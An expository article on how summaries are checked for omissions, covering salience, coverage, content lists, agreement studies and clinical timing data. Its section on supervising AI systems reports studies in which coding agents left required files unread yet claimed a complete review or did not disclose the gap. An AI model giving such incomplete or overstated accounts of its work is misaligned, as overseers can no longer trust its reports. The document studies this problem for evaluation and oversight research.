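# Checking summaries for omissions: why it repeats much of the writer's work, and how coverage is measured

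## What must a checker decide to say that a summary left something out?

A summary is a short text that stands in for a longer one. Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, defined it as the reduction of a source text by selecting, or generalising on, what is important in it. The source is the document or documents that the writer summarises, such as a patient's hospital notes or the minutes of a meeting. Language models now write many summaries, and a checker, either a person or another model, has to decide whether they are any good. Researchers often call a model in this role a judge.

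The checker looks for two kinds of error. An added-content error is a statement in the summary that the source does not support. Much of the literature calls this a hallucination, and some papers call it a commission. An omission is content that should be in the summary but isn't. Researchers have paid far more attention to added content. Reiter (2026), in *Dont ignore omissions!*, searched the 2025 papers of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and found 96 that mentioned "hallucination" and none that mentioned "omission". Yet in medicine, where both have been counted, omissions look at least as common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites two evaluations. In one, clinicians read 147 AI-written chart summaries and flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. In the other, 47% of emergency department summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. Those counts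 depend on what the clinicians thought was important, which is difficult to decide.

### Two judgements in one verdict

A checker who reports an omission is making two claims at once: this content deserved a place in the summary, and the summary does not express it. The first is a claim about salience, which means how strongly a piece of source content deserves a place in the summary, given the summary's purpose and length. The second is about coverage, the extent to which the summary expresses the content it ought to contain. To make either claim precise, researchers cut the text into content units. A content unit is one small piece of meaning, at most a clause, that a summary either expresses or does not. In these terms:

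**omissions = salient units − covered units**

The minus sign denotes set subtraction, so the omissions are the salient units that the summary doesn't express. Lin and colleagues, who built a system for finding omissions in hospital summaries, define candidate omissions in much the same way, with whole sentences as the units.

A checker of translations rarely has to make the first judgement, whether a unit is salient, because a translator should normally carry over everything and anything missing is an omission. Reiter contrasts this with most generated texts, which convey only part of their input. A checker who looked only at coverage in those texts would report nearly the whole source as missing.

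Researchers can study coverage by itself, but only if someone else has decided which facts are salient. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary covers one named fact and leaves the choice of facts out of scope. The method replaces the fact in the source with a plausible alternative (three quarters of schools become two thirds), leaves the summary unchanged, and measures how far the summary's probability falls under a language model. The fall should be larger if the summary contains the fact. On 80 pairs of summaries, each with one that covered the fact and one that lacked it, the method separated the two groups with a score of 0.76 to 0.83, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After a correction for the effect of mere rewording, the single-replacement version scored only about 0.6. So coverage is not trivial for a machine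 to judge either, at least by this method and with the fairly small models tested.

### Why most of what a summary drops, it drops rightly

Nobody can judge salience from the source alone. Sparck Jones called the general-purpose summary an illusion and argued that nobody can properly evaluate a summary without knowing its purpose. That purpose depends on the situation in which people will use the summary, who they are, what they already know, and what they want it for, such as deciding whether to read the source or avoiding having to read it. Some summaries are partial by design, so leaving something out is not always a fault. A plot summary of a novel, for example, isn't meant to describe the prose style.

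Reiter counts content as missing only if the text needs it to fulfil its purpose, and including unimportant data may even make the text less useful. For example, if a patient mentions feeling hot all the time, the consultation notes should include it, because leaving it out could lead to a wrong diagnosis. A checker needs medical knowledge to recognise this. Without that knowledge, a checker could compare the transcript and the notes word by word and still not know which differences mattered.

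The checker must also decide whether a fact is important enough for a summary of that length. A fact that belongs in a full page may not belong in three sentences, and including it anyway probably means leaving out something more important.

Lin and colleagues compared each of 2.9 million sentences from the notes of 5,000 hospital admissions with the clinician's summary of the same stay. They found that 63.5% of the sentences had no counterpart in the summary, 30.5% were indirectly related to it, and only 5.9% appeared in it directly. These figures are rough, because a language model did the labelling and its labels agreed only moderately with those of clinicians. Some of the 63.5% must be real omissions, since clinicians also forget things. But much of any hospital record is routine material such as "all other systems reviewed and are negative", and most of it doesn't belong in a summary.

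### A worked example

Suppose a teacher plans to take thirty pupils across a footbridge tomorrow. The council has an engineer's report on the bridge, and the teacher asks for a summary of at most three sentences. The report consists of ten facts, each of them one content unit:

1. An engineer inspected the Mill Lane footbridge on 3 March.
2. The inspection took two hours.
3. The weather was dry.
4. The bridge opened in 1987.
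5. The handrails are sound.
6. The deck needs new paint.
7. Two bolts at the north end have rusted through.
8. At most ten people may cross at a time.
9. New bolts will cost £400.
10. The next inspection is due in September.

The teacher receives this summary:

> An engineer inspected the Mill Lane footbridge on 3 March. Two bolts at the north end have rusted through. The next inspection is due in June.

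The last sentence is false. To show this, the checker looks in the report for the next inspection, finds unit 10 and compares the months. The checker doesn't need to know who wanted the summary or why, or to have an opinion about the paint. If the report gave no date for the next inspection, the checker would have to search all of it to be sure, which would take longer, but would still know from the summary what to look for.

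The missing fact is unit 8, and nothing in the summary points to it. An omission, in the words of Karkehabadi and colleagues, "leaves no output span to inspect". So the checker has to read all ten units and ask of each whether a teacher with thirty pupils needs it badly enough to spend part of three sentences on it. The weather and the year of opening can go. The price of bolts is the council's problem. The rusted bolts matter, and the limit of ten people matters more than anything else in the report. The date of the inspection probably deserves its place as well, because it tells the teacher how fresh the information is. That makes units 1, 7 and 8 salient. Only now does the checker turn to coverage. The summary expresses units 1 and 7, and the subtraction is short:

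{1, 7, 8} − {1, 7} = {8}

Unit 10 is not covered either, because the summary gives the wrong month. But the teacher does not need the date of the next inspection, so the wrong date is only an added-content error.

Almost all of the checker's effort went into choosing the three salient units. Sparck Jones saw the same problem in manuals for professional abstracters, which advise them to go back over the source and check that they have its main points. She objected that this advice "assumes the capability we are trying to define".

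The same summary of the same report can have different omissions for different readers. For a decorator pricing the paint work, the summary should have included unit 6 and did not need the limit on numbers. A tighter length limit also changes what counts as an omission. If there is room for only one short sentence, the teacher needs unit 8 and can do without the rest.

Two careful checkers may differ even for the same teacher. One might think that sound handrails matter to anybody in charge of children, add unit 5, and so count two omissions. The checkers disagree only about what the teacher needs, not about what the report and the summary contain.

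Evaluators usually try to settle such disputes in advance. They may draw up a content list, the set of content units they will look for in a summary. Or they may start from a reference summary, usually written by a person, which serves as the standard for judging others. Coverage is then the number of listed units that the summary expresses divided by the number on the list. The footbridge summary scores two out of three on the first checker's list and two out of four on the second's. A list makes the check repeatable and replaces an open-ended search for omissions with a series of narrow questions. But every score still depends on the list writer's judgement of salience.

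Researchers can measure how much such judgements vary between people by using chance-corrected agreement (kappa, or the closely related alpha). *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) explains this as the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that annotators reach. It is calculated as (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The correction matters most where the important units are rare. Artstein gives a case in which two annotators each mark a completely different 1% of the words in a text and still agree on 98% of the words.

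### Why the question matters for supervising AI systems

Much of the supervision of AI systems consists of a person or another model reviewing the system's work. This saves effort only where judging the work is easier than doing it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a plan for training AI systems on human feedback that explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome takes less labour or fewer insights than producing the right behaviour. They allowed for exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where the answer alone doesn't help the evaluator judge it, and suggested asking for an explanation as well.

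Leike later defended the idea at more length in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). His example is that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than a thousand hours to write and perhaps twelve to review, but separate committees reach the same decision on 77% of papers (a figure not corrected for chance). The essay also gives counterexamples. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and if a reviewer may not run suspect code, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a deliberately hidden flaw.

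Ordinary code review is a more favourable case for the checker. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that writing a correct change to a program often takes a broad search, while showing that a proposed change is wrong usually takes a few targeted checks. Their automated reviewer caught a large share of known serious faults using a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. But the test included only faults that people had already identified, so it cannot measure how many everyone missed.

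An AI agent's report on its own work is also a summary, and its source is the log of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared reports with logs in 5,851 sessions with coding agents and found that a report referred to about one action in eleven. A low figure is partly expected, because a report that named every action would be as long as the log, and few developers want to hear about each file the agent opened. The method also matches each claim to at most one action, so a sentence that sums up ten edits counts as covering only one. The figure measures coverage of the entire log without judging which actions were important, so it doesn't show how many of the unmentioned actions a supervisor needed to know about.

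*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to counting actual omissions, because its task settled part of what was important by requiring the agents to read certain files. In 67.9% of runs, the agents left at least one of these files entirely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of the incomplete runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. A supervisor who has the list of required files and the log can catch this by comparing them, but most work doesn't come with such a list.

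*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says that breaking a review into smaller questions makes it easier as long as each question is easier to judge than the whole, but that experts will probably still disagree about some of them. A check for omissions splits easily into two questions. Once somebody has named a unit of content, the checker can decide whether the summary expresses it by reading a short text. The checker must also decide whether the unit belonged in the summary, which depends on the whole source and what the reader needs. The writer had to answer that same question when writing the summary.

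## Why does finding omissions repeat much of the writer's work?

A false statement gives the checker something to look up in the source, but a missing fact does not. Someone has to think of the ten-person limit before the checker can ask whether it belonged in the footbridge summary. Most automatic tests of factual accuracy avoid this problem because, as Karkehabadi and colleagues note, they start from the summary's statements and look for support in the source.

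*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines this difference precisely for answer keys, which are lists of every acceptable answer to a question. V is the set of all possible candidates, S is the set of correct answers, and D is the drafted key. A reviewer may name any candidate and ask an oracle, an imaginary adviser who is always right, whether it belongs to S.

Wrong entries are easy to find. The reviewer asks about each entry in D, and each wrong one takes a single question to expose. For missing entries, suppose two things:

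- the reviewer asks fewer questions than there are candidates outside D;
- the reviewer has no certificate of coverage, meaning no reliable statement of how many correct answers exist or what ground they must cover.

Then the reviewer never asked about at least one candidate x outside D. The oracle would have given the same answers for two versions of S that differ only in whether they contain x, so the reviewer cannot tell a complete key from one that lacks x.

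This result applies to people as well as machines, and better judgement wouldn't change it, because the oracle is already perfect. But the result is only about certainty. A reviewer who knows the subject will ask about the most likely candidates first and may well find the missing one. Chen and colleagues accept this and claim only that the reviewer can't certify that nothing is missing. A certificate helps only partly. A reviewer who sees two answers and knows that three are correct can tell that something is missing, but still has to find it.

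### What this means for a summary

In a summary, the candidates are the content units of the source. S is the set of salient units, and D is the set that the summary covers. The checker has all the candidates on the page, which is a big advantage over somebody looking for a missing synonym. The checker can therefore certify that a summary is complete, but only by considering every unit the summary left out. The footbridge summary covers two of the report's ten units. A checker who considers only seven of the other eight has no grounds for passing the summary, since the eighth could be the limit on numbers.

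Real checkers also have no oracle to tell them which units are important. They have to judge for themselves, and people often disagree. They also need the rest of the record to judge each unit. Lin and colleagues define the salience of a sentence as the probability that a clinician would include its content, given the entire record. For example, a normal blood test may be worth mentioning if the previous one was alarming, but a checker who reads only the normal result wouldn't know that.

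### A reliable checker can do the writer's selecting

Suppose a checker answers only one question, whether a summary lacks anything important, and answers it only with yes or no. Somebody who has no idea what matters in the source could use this checker to find out:

1. Take all n units of the source as the first "summary". Nothing is missing from it.
2. Delete one unit and ask the checker whether anything important is now missing.
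3. If the answer is no, leave the unit out. If it is yes, put the unit back.
4. Do the same with the next unit, until every unit has had its turn.

After n answers, only the salient units remain. For the footbridge report, the teacher's checker objects only to the loss of units 1, 7 and 8, so ten answers produce the set {1, 7, 8}. The person deleting units needs no knowledge of bridges or school trips, because the checker's answers determine the whole selection.

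A checker who can name a summary's omissions can also choose what the summary should contain. Omissions are the salient units that a summary doesn't cover. If asked what is missing from a blank page, the checker would have to list every salient unit, because the page covers none of them.

Lin and colleagues' system for hospital summaries works much this way. It scores every sentence of the record for salience, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones, and reports those that the summary doesn't cover. The sentences it keeps would make a crude summary on their own. The system learned to score sentences from summaries that clinicians had written, so its scores approximate their judgments of what is important.

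The deletion procedure assumes that the checker is always right, that the summary can be any length, and that no unit can substitute for another. If the engineer's report also said that larger groups must split up, the checker would allow either that unit or the ten-person limit to be deleted, but not both, and the procedure would keep whichever came later in the list. The summary would still be complete and have no unnecessary units, but another summary could meet the same standard. A checker's mistake does more damage than interchangeable units do. If the checker once allows a salient unit to be deleted, every later version is incomplete, so a checker who makes no further mistakes will object to every later deletion, and all the remaining units will stay in the summary.

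The procedure also takes n answers, so it doesn't prove that any single answer takes as much work as the whole selection. Proving that requires the earlier result about certainty. Before saying "nothing is missing" about even one short summary, a checker must rule out every unit the summary leaves out.

### Length limits turn the check into a ranking

Under a length limit, a missing unit is an omission only if it matters more than something already in the summary. Suppose the teacher's summary has room for only two facts and contains the inspection date and the rusted bolts. The ten-person limit is an omission because it matters more than the date. The sound handrails may somewhat interest the teacher, but leaving them out is correct if they matter less than both facts in the summary.

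The checker therefore has to find the least important unit in the summary and compare every excluded unit with it. If the source has n units and the summary has k, finding the least important unit in the summary takes k − 1 comparisons and checking the excluded units takes n − k, for a total of n − 1. For a source of 400 units and a summary of 10, that is 399 comparisons.

A writer who starts from nothing doesn't need many more comparisons than a checker. A knock-out tournament among 400 units finds the most important one in 399 comparisons. The runner-up must have lost directly to the winner, so finding it takes at most nine more comparisons, as does finding each later place. Choosing all ten therefore takes at most 480. This count is idealised because it treats the units as equally long and their importance as a fixed ranking. On these assumptions, checking the selection takes at least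 five-sixths as many comparisons as making it.

### Why checking is still less work than writing

Suppose a summary with no strict length limit makes 10 claims, each drawn from a different sentence of a 400-sentence source. To check the summary for false statements, the checker makes 10 judgements. To certify that it omits nothing important, the checker must judge the importance of the other 390 sentences, almost as many as the 400 the writer had to judge.

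Some of these judgements are harder than others. A doctor can dismiss a routine sentence in a hospital record at a glance, while checking one claim may mean searching several pages. Many claims also condense a dozen sentences into one, so fewer than 390 would remain. The checker also doesn't have to choose the wording or order, which is most of the work for some kinds of summary.

Rejecting a summary is also much easier than passing it. Suppose that 5 of the 390 unused sentences are real omissions and the checker reads the sentences in random order. On average, the checker reaches the first omission at about the 65th sentence and can then send the summary back. If there is only one omission, a checker who reads 100 of the 390 sentences will miss it 74% of the time. Experienced checkers will do better because they know where to look first.

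A template can remove many of the judgements about importance, because its writer makes them once for all patients. In *CareTransition-Audit*, Dasula, Desikan and colleagues (2026) turned an existing framework for discharge summaries, the documents that hospitals write when patients leave, into a checklist of 46 questions, which stays the same length however long the patient's record is. Answering the questions still takes some judgement. On 50 summaries, the best of 11 language models agreed with clinicians only moderately, with a kappa of around 0.5. A general checklist also can't include a fact that matters only for one patient, such as a cat allergy in somebody who is about to move in with a cat owner.

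### Experiments with word lists and code

Chen and colleagues tested how well language models can judge single items and how well they can produce a whole set. In the main experiment, a model saw 15 English words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". It either listed all the words that fitted the rule or judged the words one at a time. The score was F1, which for a list is

**F1 = 2 × correct entries ÷ (entries listed + entries that should be there)**

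A perfect list scores 1, and both wrong entries and missing ones lower the score.

The models were four sizes of Qwen2.5, an openly available family from 2024. From the smallest to the largest, listing improved from 0.26 to 0.48 and judging from 0.60 to 0.77. Judging scored 0.25 to 0.34 higher than listing at every size. Some of that gap came from clerical errors, and in a follow-up test, 42% of the words the smallest model listed weren't among the 15. Chen and colleagues also tried a form that required a true or false for each word, so that the model couldn't skip any or stop early. This helped, but listing still scored 0.23 to 0.30 lower than judging for the three sizes tested.

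A second experiment was closer to checking a summary. The models reviewed lists of synonyms from WordNet, a large dictionary database. Some lists were intact, some had two wrong words added, and some had two right words removed. The models could propose removing or adding words.

| Qwen2.5 model | Planted extra words caught | Planted omissions found | Needless additions per intact list |
|---|---|---|---|
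| 7 billion parameters | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 14 billion parameters | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| 72 billion parameters | 86% | 38% | 5.46 |

The largest model found more of the missing words, but it also proposed far more additions to lists that needed none, an average of 5.46 per list. Some of those additions may have been good synonyms that WordNet lacks, so that figure probably overstates its errors. Even so, when a checker proposes five or six additions to a complete list, somebody else still has to judge whether any of them belong.

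A checker has to recall missing synonyms from memory, but can consult the source when checking a summary. Chen and colleagues therefore ran another version in which GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, saw all 15 words and the rule along with the drafted list. It caught 94% of the planted extras and 64% of the planted omissions, but it also proposed removals from 64% of the intact lists and additions to 54% of them. Subtracting these false-alarm rates leaves 30 percentage points for extras and only 9 for omissions, and the 9-point difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

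A reviewer who catches unsupported statements but misses omissions can make a summary more accurate by deleting those statements, but the omissions remain. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a system that had produced 43,227 school test questions. Among the errors in its answer keys, 316 were omissions and 33 were wrong inclusions. Over successive rounds of review, the wrong inclusions became rarer and the omissions more common. The ratio of omissions to wrong inclusions is rough because a commercial grading system labelled the errors, and when run again, it repeated only a quarter of its fail verdicts on this type of question.

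Three of the Qwen models did much better when they wrote a rule as a short program and a computer applied it to the words. Their F1 rose to between 0.98 and 1.00. Reasoning before answering also helped, cutting the gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.08 to 0.04 for Claude Opus 4.8, presumably because the models could go through the words one by one.

Reasoning helped less reliably with code, where the models had to write tests that would accept every correct program, working from only a description. It reduced the gap for Opus from 0.27 to 0.10 and didn't help GPT-5.1. In one benchmark, tests by the Qwen models accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, usually because the tests checked for the wrong output, which is a different kind of failure from omitting an item from a list.

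All these experiments used word lists and code, so the figures can't be applied to summaries. The rule "contains a double letter" gives a clear answer for every word, but nobody has a rule like that for what a doctor or a teacher needs to know. The results do suggest that a model will find more omissions if it is asked to judge the source unit by unit than if it is asked in a single question what is missing.

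### How long people take

If a checker has to read the source and select what matters, as the writer did, a draft should save little time when the source is long and unfamiliar. It should save more when the checker already knows the content or when the wording is the hard part. In *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing*, Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues (2021) note that translators often correct machine drafts but that the practice is rare in summarisation, perhaps because an editor has to read the whole document anyway. They expected doctors writing up their own consultations to be an exception.

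Reading the source alone can take several minutes. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians needed a median of 7 minutes and 8 seconds to read and absorb a simulated patient record before summarising it. *CARE* (2026) timed the omission check more directly. Three clinicians, all co-authors, read a source and its summary, marked important sentences that were missing, and edited the summary. They took about 11 minutes per review, whether or not software had flagged likely errors. The study didn't time them writing the same summaries from scratch.

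Studies that do make a comparison usually time people correcting an AI draft, which mixes checking with rewriting. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned eye doctors in Kyoto to correct drafts or write from scratch, using the same templates and six simulated patients. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared notes by 164 emergency clinicians who used AI drafts only some of the time. Moramarco and colleagues timed three doctors who had just listened to a mock consultation. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* looked at short emergency discharge notes, and *Using artificial intelligence to expedite and enhance plain language summary abstract writing* looked at plain-language summaries of scientific work.

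| Document | Without an AI draft | With an AI draft | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital discharge summary | 7 min 26 s | 6 min 27 s | Takayama and colleagues |
| Referral for the same patient | 2 min 50 s | 3 min 43 s | Takayama and colleagues |
| Emergency department note (editing time) | 18.4 min | 19.2 min | *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* |
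| Note of a consultation just heard | 3 min 34 s | 2 min 18 s | Moramarco and colleagues |
| Short emergency discharge note | 70 s | 32 s | *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* |
| Plain-language summary | 165 min | 98 or 115 min | *Using artificial intelligence to expedite and enhance plain language summary abstract writing* |

The discharge summaries fit the prediction fairly well. A draft saved about a minute out of seven and a half, and with only 17 doctors, even that could be chance. Expert raters still tended to give the corrected documents higher marks than those written by hand. The referrals fit less well. The doctors always wrote the referral straight after the summary, so they already knew the patient's record, but the drafts still seem to have slowed them down. This could also be chance, but Takayama and colleagues suggest that referrals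 vary more in style, so the doctors had more to change.

In the emergency department network, clinicians typed an average of 722 fewer characters for AI-assisted notes, but those who used both methods spent about as long editing AI-assisted notes as other notes, possibly because most of the time goes on reading and thinking.

The savings were larger when the task involved less reading or more writing. The three doctors who had just heard a consultation corrected an AI draft in about two-thirds of the time they took to write a note, though they had already written their own version, which may have made correcting faster. Their results also varied a lot. One cut a four-minute job to 38 seconds, while another took longer to correct a draft than to write the note. Drafts halved the time for a discharge note that took 70 seconds by hand, which can't have involved much reading. *Application of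 artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies that counted review and editing, found a clear saving overall. But the results varied widely between studies, and their pattern suggests that some unfavourable ones may never have been published.

People also misjudge how much time they save. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors believed AI drafts saved them more than 10 minutes per discharge summary. One of them said a summary takes 15 to 30 minutes to write. According to TechTarget, the computer logs showed an average saving of 2.9 minutes, which wasn't statistically significant. The researchers think revising a draft felt like less effort than writing one. Revising could also help the checker notice things. One doctor said a draft had mentioned a patient's anaemia,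 which the doctor might otherwise have overlooked.

These times don't show how thoroughly anybody looked for omissions. An editor who trusts the draft and corrects only what is on the page will finish early. Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*, asked 72 people to summarise short news articles or Reddit posts, either from scratch or by editing a summary written by another person or a model. Editing was not reliably faster, and it was slower when people were given the poor human-written summaries of Reddit posts. One participant admitted relying on the supplied summary instead of working out the article's main points, and adding nothing major. Another avoided this by doing the writer's job first: "read the passage, write my summary, and then look at the given summary".

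## Do people and models agree on what is important?

The participant who wrote a summary before looking at the supplied one still had only one person's view of what mattered in the passage. Unless other readers would choose mostly the same content, a reported omission may reflect the checker's own priorities more than a gap in the summary.

### People choosing sentences

Researchers have measured agreement on which sentences are important since the early days of automatic abstracting, when programs produced abstracts by copying sentences that contained frequent words. Rath, Resnick and Savage (1961), in *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences*, compared such programs with people. The programs chose nearly the same sentences as one another. People varied much more, though less than if they had chosen at random, and they agreed very little with the programs. Passonneau and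 Nenkova (2003), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries*, report that the six people in the 1961 study each chose 20 sentences from each of ten *Scientific American* articles. On average, all six agreed on only 1.6 sentences per article, or 8%.

The result makes agreement look lower than it is, because it counts only unanimous choices. If a sentence on one person's list has an independent 60% chance of being on each of the other five, its chance of being on all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. So the result is compatible with two people sharing as many as 12 of their 20 sentences. The real overlap was probably lower, because some sentences are more popular than others, which raises the number of unanimous choices.

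When the same people selected sentences a second time, they agreed with their own earlier choices only 55% of the time. From this, Resnick (1961), in *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences*, inferred that an article has no single set of representative sentences and may have many equally good ones.

Salton and colleagues (1997) had people extract whole paragraphs from fifty encyclopedia articles and found the results "surprisingly dissimilar". *Automatic Text Summarization by Paragraph Extraction* (Mitra, Singhal and Buckley, 1997), a companion paper, gives the details. Two readers of each article marked the paragraphs most important for summarising it, choosing a fifth of the total, but at least five. On average, one reader chose 46% of the paragraphs the other chose.

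Some of that overlap is due to chance. Mitra and colleagues also made extracts from the opening paragraph plus others drawn at random, and their figures imply that such an extract covered about 31% of a reader's choice. The chance-corrected agreement is therefore (0.46 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or only about 0.2. The opening paragraph, which usually defines the subject, also accounts for part of the agreement. When two readers had just one paragraph in common, it was the opening one half the time.

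Mitra and colleagues suggest that readers first mark everything that seems important and then cut the list to the required length. The last few cuts are difficult, and some are arbitrary. This would explain why people disagree with themselves as well as with each other. A reader with six good candidates for five places may drop a different one each time.

Studies that compare whole sentences or paragraphs also miss some agreement. In *Gold Standard Online Debates Summaries and First Experiments Towards Automatic Summarization* (2017), annotators choosing sentences from online debates reached a kappa of only 0.28, partly because they picked different sentences with the same meaning. A checker who compared content units would count those choices as the same.

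People also seem to agree more when the summary is very short, probably because the few most important sentences are the easiest to identify. Passonneau and Nenkova cite an experiment in which people agreed well on short summaries of single documents and less well when they had to write longer ones. *Centroid-based summarization of multiple documents* reports high agreement between judges overall, but lower agreement when the summary grew from 10% of the source to 20% or 30%. Detailed guidelines don't remove the disagreement. In *Artemis* (2020), five judges followed a step-by-step procedure and still reached an alpha of only 0.46. Each could put three sentences in the final short summary, and at least three judges agreed on an average of 1.3 sentences.

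### The effect of a guiding question

In most of these studies, people had to pick what was important without knowing who would read the summary or why. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, tested the effect of giving people more guidance. Five people summarised each of 100 news articles, which averaged 16.6 sentences, and highlighted the sentences they had used. In one version of the task, they covered whatever they considered most important. In the other, their summaries had to answer three questions that other people had written about the article. For an article about an unsuccessful auction of the old letters from Yankee Stadium, one question was who owned the letters.

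| Average number of sentences per article chosen by | Free choice | With three questions |
|---|---|---|
| at least one person | 5.41 | 4.52 |
| at least two people | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| at least three people | 0.63 | 1.39 |
| all five people | 0.03 | 0.25 |

When the five people chose freely what to highlight, a majority agreed on less than one sentence per article. But the counts imply that each person highlighted only about 1.6 sentences per article, so there wasn't much to agree on. If they had highlighted the same number at random, a majority would have agreed on about 0.13 sentences per article. The counts also imply that any two people shared about 23% of their sentences when they chose freely and 45% when they had the questions.

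The questions roughly doubled the overlap, but they supplied more than a purpose. A writer who knew only that the reader collects baseball memorabilia would still have to decide what a collector wants to know. A question about who owns the letters specifies the fact to look for, which makes it closer to an entry on a content list. The experiment shows that people agree more once somebody has made part of the selection for them, but not how much they would agree if they knew only who the summary was for.

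### What models select and how they rate it

Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, studied what 13 language models treat as important when they write. The method has four steps:

1. Each model summarises every source in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. A tighter limit forces it to drop more, presumably starting with what it ranks lowest.
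2. GPT-4o writes questions that summaries of that type of source tend to answer, such as who took part in a study. The researchers merge the duplicates, which leaves between 10 and 21 questions for each type.
3. Another model answers each question from the full source and splits the answer into single claims.
4. A checking model finds the share of those claims that each summary expresses.

If a trial abstract contains four claims about side effects and a 50-word summary includes two of them, the question about side effects scores 0.5 at that length. The questions that still score well in very short summaries are the ones the model treats as most important. The sources were 200 clinical trial abstracts, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts.

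The models' summaries showed a clear order of priority. A trial's topic and the condition it treated usually appeared even in 10-word summaries, while the study design appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Each model also included much the same claims every time. Over five attempts at the same summary, its agreement with itself about which claims to include was around 0.80 (alpha) for the trial abstracts and 0.75 for the other three types. The models were much more consistent than Rath's readers, but the researchers had used a setting that keeps a model close to its most likely output.

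They then asked each model directly to rate each question's importance from 1 to 5. Eighteen experts rated the same questions: three physicians for the trials and five researchers or students for each of the other types. The next table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two sets of scores put the questions in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The baseline comes from random ratings or random extracts.

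| Comparison | Average model | Best model | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's ratings, repeated | 0.45 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| A model's summaries, repeated | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Ratings and summaries by the same model | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Model's ratings and experts' ratings | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Model's summaries and experts' ratings | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The 0.98 compares averages over a whole collection of documents, and even random extracts score 0.92 on the same measure, so the alphas of 0.75 to 0.80 are a better guide to how consistent the models are. The models' summaries matched the experts' priorities (bottom row) hardly better than random extracts did.

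The experts didn't agree much with each other either. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for meetings, 0.46 for trials, 0.26 for the linguistics sections and 0.16 for the astrophysics ones, an average of 0.37. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.53, so they matched the experts at least as well as the experts matched one another. Trienes and colleagues warn against treating the expert ratings as a gold standard, because what people call important may differ from what they would put in a summary. The experts wrote no summaries, so nobody knows whether their ratings would have predicted their own choices any better than the models' ratings predicted the models' choices.

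### Why the gap matters for a judge

Even if a model writes consistent summaries, these results suggest that it mostly won't apply the same priorities when it judges summaries. Judging is more like the rating task because the model must state what is important, which it doesn't have to do when it selects content for a summary.

The judge's priorities may be better than the writer's. All three physicians gave the top rating to a trial's significant statistical results. The models rated these results 4.0 out of 5, but their importance in the models' summaries was equivalent to only 2.5. A judge that acted on its own ratings would rightly object to such a summary, even one it had written itself. On average, the ratings also agreed with the experts slightly better than the summaries did. But the ratings were unsteady, so a judge that relied on them might object to an omission on one run and accept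 it on the next.

A developer could try to get at the steadier selection by having the judge write its own summary first and then compare the two, but this repeats the writer's work. If the writer and the judge are the same model, they will probably leave out the same things, and the comparison won't reveal those omissions. Choosing a judge from another company may not help much, since models from the same family didn't consistently agree more with each other than with models from other families.

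The raters scored questions for a whole type of document, such as trial abstracts in general. In real judging, the judge works from a particular source, which may show, for example, that this trial's side effects were unusually severe. Some of the gap between ratings and summaries may therefore come from the rating task and not from the models.

### Newer models

All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier. The stronger ones generally gave more consistent ratings, which also matched their own summaries more closely. Later studies have tested newer models, but none has repeated the whole experiment.

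Ai, Thronson and colleagues (2026), in *The Sum of All Summaries*, tested GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Sonnet 5 on 32 English documents of 16 kinds, from courtroom transcripts to travel guides. The test data came from *Not Worth Mentioning?* by Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine (2026), who regard direct marking of important sentences as unstable. They instead collected five human summaries of each document, and people marked which clauses of the source each summary used. A clause counted as salient if at least one summary used it.

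Ai and colleagues first asked the models to pick the clauses that best described the document. The F1 between the two models' lists was 0.464, rising to 0.638 with one worked example. When the models instead had to find the clauses that a given summary drew on, their agreement was 0.716 without an example and 0.767 with one. So the two models agreed much more about what a summary contained than about what was important.

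Much of the disagreement in the first test seems to have been about how many clauses to pick. Of the clauses GPT chose, 74% were in somebody's summary, but it found only 16% of all the salient ones. Claude's list was more than twice as long, and the reported scores imply that it included about four-fifths of GPT's choices. Two lists of such different lengths can't have a high F1, even if the longer one contains everything in the shorter. The instructions hadn't said how much to include or what counted as salient, and the example presumably helped by showing both.

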